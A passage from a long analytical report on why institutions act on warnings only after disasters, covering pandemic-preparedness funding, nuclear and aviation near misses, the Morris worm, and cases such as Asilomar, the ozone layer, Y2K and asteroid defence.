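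SWP argues that SARS and MERS reassured governments elsewhere, because neither spread as widely as experts had feared. In 2009 the WHO declared a swine flu pandemic that turned out milder than expected, and a Council of Europe investigation accused health authorities of causing unjustified panic and wasting money. That criticism gave officials a reason to act more slowly the next time.

### Panic and neglect

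Public health officials describe a cycle of "panic and neglect," in which money and attention surge after a shock and decline before the next one. After someone mailed anthrax to American journalists and senators in September and October 2001, for example, Congress greatly increased grants for health emergencies, then let them shrink.

| Funding | High point | Later level | Change before inflation |
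|---|---|---|---|
| US grants to state and local health departments | $940 million (2002) | $675 million (2020) | −28% |
| US grants to prepare hospitals | $515 million (2004) | $276 million (2020) | −46% |
| Health aid from all donors worldwide | $80 billion (2021) | $39 billion (2025) | −51% |

The last row covers all health aid, and much of the 2021 figure was temporary spending on Covid, so a large fall was to be expected. But donors kept cutting after the pandemic money had gone. Think Global Health's *The State of Global Health Funding* (2026) reports that Britain made the largest cut in 2026, while Japan increased its funding.

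With Ebola, funding rose and fell faster. In December 2014 Congress approved $5.4 billion in emergency money. In 2016 the White House moved more than $500 million of it to fight Zika, because Congress took over seven months to approve new funds. By early 2018 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was planning to scale back its epidemic work in 39 of 49 countries when the Ebola money ran out, though Congress later replaced some of it.

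Stockpiles decay in the same way. The United States handed out about 85 million high-grade masks from its national stockpile during the 2009 swine flu pandemic and never replaced most of them. In March 2020 the stockpile held about 12 million. A country can refill a mask stockpile more easily than an oil reserve, but it has to do so before everyone else wants masks. Politicians have little reason to insist on refilling it early, since voters tend to reward disaster relief more than preparation.

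The closure of PREDICT, a $200 million American government programme that looked for dangerous viruses in wild animals, became famous after Covid. The programme began in 2009 and ended in September 2019, three months before the first reports from Wuhan. But it had reached the end of its second five-year term, and officials were already planning a successor. Some virologists also doubted that cataloguing animal viruses could predict a pandemic and thought the money would be better spent watching for infections in people. PREDICT found more than 160 new coronaviruses but gave no warning of Covid.

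The other was a White House directorate for global health security, which President Obama's staff set up after Ebola. In May 2018 President Trump's national security adviser merged it into a larger office, and its head left. Tim Morrison, who ran the merged office, said later that the work had continued with a smaller and better-organised staff, but nobody at that level still had epidemics as their only job. President Biden restored the directorate in 2021, and in December 2022 Congress wrote a pandemic office into law. By mid-2025 the second Trump administration had left the office almost without staff, though it still exists in statute, as the Office of Technology Assessment does.

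Preparedness has not declined everywhere. NTI's *The Africa Health Security Index* (2026) finds that 52 of 54 African countries raised their scores by at least one point between 2021 and 2026, with gains in laboratories and disease surveillance. Such scores predicted Covid deaths poorly, so the gains are better evidence that governments kept building capacity than that their people are safer. The index also warns of unstable funding.

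### What governments have built since Covid

The WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a binding treaty, on 20 May 2025 (WHO). That was 64 months after the COVID-19 emergency declaration. They revised the health regulations 26 months after the first global SARS alert, but negotiators had already been working on that revision for eight years when the alert came.

The treaty cannot take effect yet because members have not finished its annex on sharing viruses and vaccines. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens. In return, participating vaccine makers would give the WHO access to 20% of their production in a pandemic, at least half of it free. Poorer countries want a firm guarantee of those benefits because many waited months for Covid vaccines. Companies and some richer governments worry about the cost and delays to research.

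WHO member states missed their first deadline for agreeing on the pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) system, the World Health Assembly of May 2026. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September they were still negotiating which pathogens the system should cover, which laboratories and databases would take part, and who would oversee it. Several delegations saw no reason to hurry. One of the treaty's architects disagreed that month, in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). On 12 October the UN General Assembly adopted a political declaration on pandemics, which Decoster (2026), in *IHP news 902*, calls a small success in very difficult times.

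Brazil's ambassador said in News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) that two more weeks of talks in November brought considerable progress on both access and benefits. Members now aim to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Even then, 60 countries must ratify the treaty before it takes effect, and until it does, it counts as an announcement under the dating rule.

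The United States will not be among them. President Trump ordered its withdrawal from the WHO on his first day back in office, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The administration blamed the organisation for mishandling Covid and for depending too much on China. The United States had been the WHO's largest donor, and members cut the organisation's planned budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion.

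After the cuts came an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the best-known Ebola virus. The Global Health Security Network's *Final Conference Report GHS2026* (2026) describes how the outbreak was growing and money for preparedness was under pressure when health specialists met in Kuala Lumpur in June 2026. Regulators had approved an Ebola vaccine after the West African epidemic, but it targets a different species of the virus.

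Covid also led to two forecasting centres. The WHO opened its Hub for Pandemic and Epidemic Intelligence in Berlin in September 2021, with about $100 million from Germany. The CDC launched its Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics in April 2022 with $200 million of emergency money, and later relied on around $50 million a year from Congress. Both survived the first budget rounds after the emergency. The American centre was still publishing its outlook for the winter respiratory season in August 2025, and that October the WHO released a new version of the software that the Berlin hub uses to scan for outbreaks.

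Both centres have a regular product and specialist staff, which is more than most of their counterparts had in 2019. Their weaker point is access to data. The CDC depends largely on what American states agree to send it, and the Berlin hub on what governments share and what it can find on the public internet. If the next outbreak starts somewhere that hides its cases, both centres will have to forecast from the same kind of fragmentary information that reached ProMED in December 2019.

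## Technological accidents: what near misses did and did not set off

Engineers trying to prevent technological accidents, like disease forecasters, depend on what other people choose to report. Their best early evidence is often an event that did no harm. Before several well-known accidents, someone had seen almost the same thing happen, but the people who most needed to know never heard about it. Industries and governments mostly built systems for sharing these warnings after an accident had killed people or wrecked something expensive. With such systems, they do learn from near misses, though they usually make only small repairs.

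### One event, two readings

In the strict sense, a near miss stops one event short of an accident, and each event in the chain is a precursor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, defines precursors numerically. Its analysts take an event that happened and calculate how likely it was to go on to damage the reactor's core:

P(core damage | the event and the state of the plant at the time)

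An event counts as a precursor if the probability that it would lead to core damage is at least one in a million. An event with a 7% probability would damage a core about once in every 14 repetitions.

*How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) defines near misses as events in which chance helped to avert failure. People often disagree about how large a part chance played. If a pilot swerves to avoid a helicopter, an official can conclude that the pilot's training worked or that two aircraft nearly collided, and both are true. Researchers call the first reading "resilient" and the second "vulnerable". Most people find near misses reassuring, according to *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article from AIHA, an American association of workplace health specialists.

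Dillon and Tinsley asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a space mission that succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one whose mission failed.

In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a rover across Mars through a severe storm that had a 40% chance of wrecking its wheels. Some of them also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About three-quarters of that group drove on, compared with 13% of the others.

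Feeling safer after a near miss can be reasonable when the risk is uncertain. Suppose the chance that a storm wrecks a rover is either 40% or 5%, and we think both equally likely. The chance of surviving three storms is 0.6³, or 22%, in the first case and 0.95³, or 86%, in the second. After the rover survives three storms, the probability that the risk is 40% falls from 50% to 20%. But Dillon and Tinsley's participants already knew that the risk was 40%, so they had no such reason to feel safer. The researchers concluded that people with near-miss information felt safer without necessarily believing that the probability had changed.

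The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and were more cautious when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Most of these choices were hypothetical, so the experiments don't show how often real organisations make the mistake of taking more risks after a near miss.

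### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A misleading gauge made the operators think there was too much water, so they turned off the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. The reactor was running at only about 9% power, the operators found the open valve after about 20 minutes, and nobody was hurt. NRC analysts later put the chance of core damage at about 7%.

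According to Devanney's *A Little Background*, the plant's owner made a minor change to its own emergency procedures. Joe Kelly, an engineer at the reactor's designer, Babcock & Wilcox, circulated a memo on 1 November suggesting new instructions for operators. In February 1978 a senior colleague, Bert Dunn, warned that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the fuel. The company did not pass the warning to its other customers. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, raised a similar concern that April and waited nine months for a reply.

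One of those customers ran Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a relief valve had also stuck open in March 1978. Staff then installed an indicator light, but it showed only that the control system had signalled the valve to close, not whether the valve had closed. On 28 March 1979 the valve stuck open again. The light misled the operators, who cut back the emergency pumps, and about half the core melted.

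Newspapers reported that summer that Babcock & Wilcox's analyses of Davis-Besse might have prevented the Three Mile Island accident or greatly reduced its consequences. The NRC's *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse* records that NRC staff had to assess that claim. Sending the analyses to Three Mile Island might not have been enough. Analysts with no nuclear background screened reports from other plants there, and their summaries could take months to reach the training department, which held one two-hour class a year on them.

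Whether Three Mile Island was a near miss depends on what we count as harm. It released little radiation and caused no immediate deaths. *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown* (Marsh, 2023), an entry in a chemical engineers' database, classifies it as a near miss that cost $973 million. But about 140,000 people left their homes, and the owner lost a reactor. The industry had ignored the near miss at Davis-Besse, which cost almost nothing, but it reacted quickly to Three Mile Island.

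### How INPO works

In December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear companies founded and funded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It collects reports of mishaps from every plant and sends the lessons to the others, which nobody did after the 1977 incident at Davis-Besse.

INPO also inspects each plant about every two years. A team of roughly 20 people, some from competing companies, spends two weeks watching the staff work, and INPO then grades the plant from 1 to 5 against its own standards. Chief executives learn each other's grades at a private annual meeting, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. A badly run plant therefore costs its owner money and embarrasses its chief executive in front of the people whose opinion may matter most. The other companies have good reason to care how each plant is run,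 because a serious accident at one could close all the others.

The Option Space, a newsletter that compared several historical disasters, describes this arrangement as neither pure self-regulation nor traditional government regulation. The NRC can still fine a company or shut its plant. In 1987 it closed Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then bluntly told the owner's board that the company's management had failed, and the two top executives soon left.

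It is hard to tell how much INPO improved safety. American plants became more reliable over the following decades, but the NRC tightened its rules in the same period, and INPO keeps its inspection reports private. INPO's inspections also missed corrosion at Davis-Besse, where workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only about a centimetre of lining to hold in the pressure.

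### Chernobyl's two treaties

The Soviet Union had its own warning before Chernobyl. In 1983, engineers testing a reactor of the same type at Ignalina in Lithuania found that its control rods, which shut the reactor down, could briefly raise its power as they entered the core. The designers told other plants that they would restrict how far operators could withdraw the rods, but never did. The flaw in the rods probably contributed to the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, just after the operators pressed the shutdown button.

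Two days after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected radiation from it. The Soviet government had not yet disclosed the accident, and no treaty had required it to warn its neighbours. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two binding conventions. One requires governments to notify others of an accident that could spread radiation across borders, and the other sets out how countries request and provide emergency help.

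The Option Space credits this speed largely to the IAEA. The agency already had nuclear experts and lawyers who could draft a treaty, and the Soviet Union was already a member. Organizers of a new forum would first have had to persuade both sides in the Cold War to attend. The OECD excluded the Soviet Union, and the UN's disaster office dealt with relief. The IAEA had also published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, so its lawyers had existing text to work from.

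But the two conventions dealt only with the aftermath of an accident. Governments did not adopt a treaty on the safety of the plants themselves until 1994. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, which had the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, the IAEA's members agreed only on a non-binding action plan. An existing agency can help governments act quickly, but it can't make them willing to act.

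Nuclear operators adopted INPO's approach internationally in 1989, when they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators. The approach existed before the accident, as did what the treaties drew on.

### The warning that stayed with one airline

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport near Washington in cloud. It was still 44 nautical miles away when the controller cleared it for the approach without giving a minimum altitude. The captain took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet. The plane hit a mountain about 25 miles from the airport, and all 92 people on board died.

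Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. The crew reported it through an anonymous reporting programme that United had recently started. The airline warned its own pilots and notified the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but there was no accepted way to tell other airlines' pilots, as NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996) explains.

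TWA itself had written to the FAA about the ambiguous wording in 1970, calling the situation potentially disastrous. The FAA sent its controllers a cautionary notice that December but cancelled it six months later. FAA witnesses told the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, that they had not known of any possible misunderstanding. The NTSB rejected that testimony in its *Aircraft Accident Report* (1975) and said it was "most unfortunate" that nobody had been free to report and investigate the earlier near miss more openly.

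People had raised the idea of a national reporting system at the hearings on the FAA's creation in 1958, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The FAA announced one about five months after the crash, as Flight Safety Foundation's *‘Inadequacies and … a Misunderstanding’* recounts. It asked pilots to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA recognised that this would discourage pilots from reporting and asked NASA to run the system instead, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976, 16 months after the crash.

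### How the reporting system works

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends a report to NASA, which has no power to punish them.
2. Two analysts read it within five working days. They pass reports of crimes or accidents to the authorities with the names still attached.
3. For all other reports, NASA removes anything that could identify the people involved. It returns the part of the form with the reporter's name as a receipt and keeps no copy.
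4. If the report describes a hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it. It also adds selected reports to a public database and discusses some in a monthly newsletter.

The system gives reporters limited immunity. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule if it learns of the event from another source. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's certificate if the violation was unintentional and involved no crime or accident, and the pilot reported it within ten days and has no violation on record from the previous five years. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) adds that NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

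| Period | Reports per month |
|---|---|
| Early years, from 1976 | About 400 |
| March 1996 | 2,568 |
| 2023, average | 8,841 |
| February 2026 | 8,846 |

NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) counts more than 2.3 million reports and 8,150 alerts, or about one alert for every 280 reports. Filing a report is easier now, and the promise of immunity gives people a reason to do it, so the growth in reports doesn't mean that flying has become more dangerous.

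Most of the resulting changes are small. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted marking that pilots could misread in bad weather. After another, the FAA arranged to correct a chart that differed from the one controllers used. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

The FAA also ordered airlines to install devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground, which it considers a more important result of the crash. According to the FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*, these devices and their successors helped cut the rate of such crashes from one in every 3 million flights to less than one in 20 million.

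### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself between computers on the early internet. It spread by exploiting flaws in common software and guessing weak passwords. Morris designed it to check whether a computer already had a copy, but one time in seven it copied itself regardless, so copies accumulated until the machines became unusable. The program destroyed no files, but a rough estimate at the time was that it infected 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet.

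A friend of Morris posted anonymous instructions for stopping the worm, but most people didn't receive them for more than a day, partly because administrators had disconnected their computers from the network. The worm had a precursor in December 1987, when a program that displayed a Christmas tree and mailed itself to the user's contacts clogged a university network and IBM's internal one, but that didn't lead to a response centre.

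This time, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, responded within weeks by setting up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University, in a software institute that the Defense Department already funded. CERT took reports by telephone at any hour, kept victims' names confidential, put victims in touch with experts and published advisories.

CERT was less good at spreading the lessons quickly. It usually waited for a software maker to fix a flaw before announcing it, which gave slow companies little reason to hurry. In 1993 frustrated specialists started Bugtraq, a mailing list that published flaws openly. In 2000 CERT said it would normally publish a flaw 45 days after receiving the report, whether or not a fix was ready.

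### What let a near miss count

| Accident | Earlier warning | Time between them | Response to the accident | Months after the accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TWA 514, December 1974 | United flight, October 1974 | 6 weeks | Reporting system at NASA | 16 |
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Davis-Besse, September 1977 | 18 months | INPO | 9 |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Ignalina tests, 1983 | About 3 years | Two conventions | 5 |
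| Morris worm, November 1988 | Christmas tree program, December 1987 | 11 months | CERT | Less than 2 |

Each of the four accidents led to a lasting institution, but none of the four earlier warnings did. The table includes only cases that ended in an accident, so it leaves out near misses that prompted a repair in time. NASA's files contain many of those.

The two fastest responses came from organisations that already existed. The IAEA had lawyers, and DARPA had money and a software institute. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that a disaster's effect on the political agenda depends partly on how the people who work on the problem are organised. INPO fits that finding, because a small group of companies with a shared fear could found it without waiting for Congress.

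The earlier warnings failed at different points. At Babcock & Wilcox, engineers wrote memos that correctly warned of the danger, but nobody with a clear duty to tell customers did so. United's pilots reported their mistake because they trusted their airline's programme, but the lesson reached only United and the FAA. A near miss is therefore more likely to lead to preventive action when somebody has a duty or a strong incentive to report it, and when a neutral body receives the report and can warn everyone exposed to the same danger.

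American aviation had all of this by 2013, when an airliner and a helicopter nearly collided close to Reagan airport in Washington. Claims Journal's *‘Systemic’ Flaws Led to Fatal Midair Crash Near Washington* (2026) reports that a working group formed after that near miss. The group recommended moving or removing the helicopter route, but the FAA did neither, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. Flying magazine counts more than 15,000 near misses between airliners and helicopters around the airport from October 2021 to December 2024, 85 of them extremely close. The larger figure uses a broad definition, and the frequency of harmless encounters may have made the danger look routine.

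On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near the airport, killing all 67 people on board. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) blames the FAA for failing to analyse the data properly or act on its own controllers' advice. The FAA had received the reports and could have moved the route, but nothing compelled it to respond. It closed that part of the route within two months of the collision.

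## Cases where the capacity came first

In aviation, nuclear power and computing, near misses led to lasting institutions only after an accident followed. People organised against the dangers of genetic engineering, damage to the ozone layer, the year 2000 computer fault and asteroids before any of these caused a disaster. Under the dating rule, though, most of these cases are weaker exceptions than they seem.

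### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist objected, and Berg postponed that part of his work. By 1973 researchers had a much easier way to make recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different species. Biologists who heard about the new method at a conference that June voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the risks.

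The academy put Berg in charge. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter with four requests, which Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, sets out:

1. Scientists everywhere should hold off from experiments that might give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or that used DNA from animal viruses.
2. They should think carefully before putting any other animal DNA into bacteria.
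3. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, should set up a committee to assess the hazards and write guidelines.
4. Scientists from around the world should meet early in 1975.

Everyone observed the pause, according to Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, though both helped to organise the meeting that followed.

In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA research. They had very little evidence about the hazards. A British microbiologist asked the panel with the most detailed safety proposals how many of its members had handled organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted they had too little experience. On the third evening, lawyers described the lawsuits and government regulation that might follow an accident, which made the scientists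 more eager to agree on their own rules. Only four or five voted against the final statement. The NIH committee met for the first time the next day and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) matched the strength of the precautions to the estimated risk.

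| Level | Some of the precautions | Example of an experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Lab coats, no eating or smoking | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature |
| Low | No sucking liquids into a pipette by mouth | Using DNA from most cold-blooded animals |
| Moderate | Gloves, and air pressure that keeps germs in | Using unsorted DNA from mammals or birds |
| High | Air locks, showers and filtered exhaust air | Adding drug resistance to the most virulent human germs |

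The scientists also wanted biological containment, using bacteria and carrier DNA that can't survive outside a laboratory. In June 1976 the NIH issued stricter guidelines with separate scales for the two kinds of barrier, P1 to P4 for the laboratory and EK1 to EK3 for the bacteria. To reach EK2, researchers had to show that no more than about one bacterium in 100 million could preserve the foreign DNA under ordinary conditions. Work on unsorted primate DNA required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. Singer's *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1977) notes that nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system for approval and that few P4 laboratories existed, so hardly anyone could do such work. The guidelines ruled out some experiments, including any with genes for very powerful toxins.

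The organisers deliberately left out biological weapons. David Baltimore, who opened the meeting, said the technology was possibly the most potent one for biological warfare, but that the meeting was not designed to deal with that. One working group wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against altering microbes for military use, and the organisers dropped the request. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, adds that the Soviet Union had already started a weapons programme using recombinant DNA. The organisers also set aside the ethics of altering plants, animals and people, partly for lack of time and partly because such uses seemed remote.

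The guidelines did not cover private companies either. They were not law, though federal agencies could enforce them on the researchers they funded (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Companies complied voluntarily, according to *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025).

The NIH began substantially relaxing the rules at the end of 1978. Berg and Singer reported in 1995 that scientists had done millions of experiments with no documented hazard to public health, and Imperiale and Casadevall think the early fears were greatly overstated. The NIH system therefore counts as capacity built before any shock, but only partial capacity, because it had no right to data from companies or military laboratories. We can't credit it with preventing a disaster, because there may have been none to prevent.

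It came about mostly through argument, though a near miss also contributed. In the 1950s millions of people had received polio vaccine contaminated with the virus SV40. By 1973 researchers had found no sign that the virus had given them cancer, but biologists knew that a laboratory virus could reach the public unnoticed.

### The ozone layer

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy this ozone. CFCs are so stable that they drift up unchanged until strong sunlight breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. Each chlorine atom can then destroy one ozone molecule after another without being used up.

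Nobody had measured any such loss, but the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) had organised an international research plan within three years, and the United States moved to ban CFCs in most spray cans in the late 1970s. Progress then slowed. Estimates of future damage varied widely from year to year, and opponents used the uncertainty to question the theory, as UNEP's *Vienna Convention at 40* recounts.

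On 22 March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which 20 of them signed at the time. It committed them to research, monitoring and "appropriate measures" but set no limits on CFCs. Eight weeks later, on 16 May, three British scientists reported the ozone hole in *Nature*. Springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen to about 40% below its 1960s level.

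The convention is a weaker case of foresight than the order of those two dates suggests. The hole had been growing since about 1979, and the convention did not take effect until 1988, so under the dating rule it was only an announcement when the news broke. The monitoring is a better example of early capacity. British scientists had measured ozone at Halley Bay since the 1950s, for most of that time without finding anything alarming. About 150 scientists from several countries had also begun a joint assessment of the ozone layer in 1984.

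American satellites had recorded the low values too, but the British published first. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, told the Senate that computers had automatically rejected the satellite readings as errors (Benedick, 2005, in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*). NASA scientists have since said that the software only flagged the readings, which they were already checking.

Formal talks on limiting CFCs began in December 1986, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. People disagree about how much the ozone hole influenced the treaty. The Option Space treats it as the warning shot that made the issue urgent. Benedick maintains that the treaty was preventive, because most scientists still thought the hole was an anomaly that might have natural causes. Grevsmühl and Briday (2023), in *Satellite images as tools of visual diplomacy*, accept that negotiators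 officially ignored the hole, but show that NASA's coloured maps of it appeared in Senate hearings, the international assessment and presentations to diplomats. The scientist who led that assessment recalled that the maps made an impression on European delegates in particular.

The timetable is the best evidence that the ozone hole did not start the negotiations. In 1985, before the discovery of the hole was published, a group of countries including the United States persuaded the others to let UNEP reopen talks on a protocol and aim to finish within two years. Governments roughly kept to that schedule. The hole probably made it easier to agree on large cuts, but we can't tell how large they would have been without it.

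The Option Space also says that the chemical company DuPont had already developed profitable substitutes, which is only partly right. DuPont began looking for alternatives in the mid-1970s and published a list of suitable compounds in 1980. Maxwell (1997) argues that international limits offered the company new and more profitable markets as its CFC business declined. But in March 1988, six months after the signing, company officials still thought that substitutes for key uses, mainly refrigeration, were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. When governments signed, they knew that substitutes were possible, but these were not yet available for every use.

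The original Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by about the end of the century. Proof that CFCs were depleting the ozone layer came afterwards. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had also thinned over North America, Europe and Asia. Governments later extended the treaty from 8 chemicals to more than 90.

Monitoring began before the ozone hole appeared and controls came after it, but both came before any widespread harm to people. The forecasts behind the treaty were right about the cause but badly underestimated the damage. Chlorine over Antarctica had roughly tripled from its natural level with no visible effect on ozone. When it rose above about two parts per billion, the springtime ozone collapsed, which none of the models had predicted.

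### The year 2000 fault

Early programmers saved scarce computer memory by storing only the last two digits of a year. A program that calculated age by subtraction would correctly give 34 in 1999 for someone born in 1965 (99 − 65), but a year later it would give −65 (00 − 65). Programs used similar calculations to determine when a loan was due, when a pension started and when a machine needed servicing.

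The computer scientist Bob Bemer warned about the year 2000 problem in print in 1971, but few organisations did much until the mid-1990s. By then small failures had begun. Some shops couldn't accept credit cards that expired in 2000, and a Michigan grocer sued the supplier of its tills in 1997 because such cards crashed them. When Chrysler set the clocks forward at a car plant as a test, the security system shut down and nobody could get out.

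In February 1998 President Clinton created a council to coordinate the American Y2K effort. Federal agencies had to list their systems, decide which mattered most, repair or replace those, test them and put them back into use. They reported progress to the White House budget office every quarter. GAO audited the work, and a House subcommittee published grades for each agency, some of them failing. Bank examiners checked banks in a similar way. To encourage companies to share information about faults and repairs, Congress gave them some legal protection when they did, much as aviation regulators protect pilots who report mistakes. About a quarter of the federal government's most important systems were ready in 1997, and more than 99% were by mid-December 1999.

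The Commerce Department estimated that the United States would spend about $100 billion on fixing the Year 2000 computer problem, including about $8.5 billion by the federal government. Worldwide estimates ranged from $300 billion to $600 billion. These totals are rough, partly because many organisations also took the chance to replace old computers.

Little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The Pentagon had trouble processing data from some spy satellites for a few days. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

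Critics soon asked whether the effort had been necessary. Italy, Russia and South Korea had started late and spent much less, yet they also had few serious problems, as did small firms and schools that had done almost nothing. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued that many organisations could have waited and repaired whatever broke.

The comparison has weaknesses. Countries that spent little often relied less on old, custom-built systems, and they could buy software that American and European companies had already paid to fix. Some also did a lot of work in the last months of 1999. The comparison is good evidence that rich countries overspent on minor systems, but much weaker evidence that a large bank could have left its record systems unrepaired, since tests had shown that such systems failed.

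Of the four cases, Y2K is the clearest example of capacity built before the shock. The capacity addressed the right danger and was working when the date arrived, and it was built in response to an argument backed by small failures. It also passed the funding test, though the council closed in 2000 once its job was done. But even though the deadline was known exactly, most of the work began a quarter of a century after Bemer's warning.

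### Asteroids

In 1908 an object perhaps 50 metres across exploded over Siberia and flattened about 2,000 square kilometres of forest. Almost nobody lived there, and no government set up a search for similar objects. After an asteroid passed within about 700,000 kilometres of the Earth in 1989, Congress asked NASA to study the danger. The resulting 1992 report proposed a network of telescopes, which Congress did not fund.

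In July 1994 pieces of a broken comet struck Jupiter and left dark marks as large as Earth. That same week a House committee asked NASA for a plan to find large objects that might hit Earth. In 1998 NASA set itself the goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide within ten years, and it succeeded a few years late. Congress also asked it to find 90% of those at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but by 2025 astronomers had found fewer than half.

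On 15 February 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia and injured around 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass. Nobody had detected it beforehand, because it was small and approached from the direction of the Sun. The explosion was one of several reasons NASA opened its Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016. The agency's budget for planetary defence had already risen from about $4 million in 2009 to about $20 million in 2012, and in 2014 its inspector general criticised how it managed the programme. When the asteroid exploded, a UN committee was already meeting in Vienna to discuss plans for an international warning network.

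NASA tested a way to deflect asteroids before any emergency required it. In September 2022 it crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one and poses no threat to Earth. The collision shortened each orbit, which had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes, by about 33 minutes. NASA had set 73 seconds as the minimum for success.

The warning system's best test so far was 2024 YR4, an asteroid roughly 60 metres wide that a telescope in Chile found on 27 December 2024. Two triggers were already in place. If an object wider than 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth, the international network issues a notification. If the object is also wider than 50 metres and could hit within 50 years, a group of space agencies starts to consider a mission. The chance that 2024 YR4 would strike on 22 December 2032 passed 1% in late January 2025, and the network issued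 its notification on 29 January. The estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February and fell to 0.004% within a week.

A rise followed by a sudden fall is normal. Astronomers know only that the asteroid will cross somewhere along a certain stretch of space, so in the simplest case:

chance of impact = width of the Earth ÷ length of that stretch

The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide. If the stretch where the object might pass is 1.27 million kilometres long and includes the Earth, the chance of impact is 1%. Better measurements might narrow the stretch to 410,000 kilometres, and if the Earth is still inside, the chance rises to 3.1%. Once the Earth falls outside, the chance drops almost to zero. An alarm at 1% will therefore nearly always be false. False alarms are acceptable here because the first response is to point more telescopes at the object, which takes few resources and usually settles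 whether it will hit.

Whether capacity came before the shock depends on the size of the asteroid. Serious detection capacity exists for objects a kilometre wide, which could disrupt the whole world, and none has hit in modern times. Capacity is partial for objects big enough to destroy a city, because astronomers haven't found most of them and no spacecraft is on standby. In 2013, there was almost no capacity for objects the size of the one that exploded over Chelyabinsk that year.

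### What the cases have in common

| Feature | Recombinant DNA | Ozone | Year 2000 fault | Asteroids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A date or calculable probability | No | Rough projections only | Exact date | Yes |
| A small expert community | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
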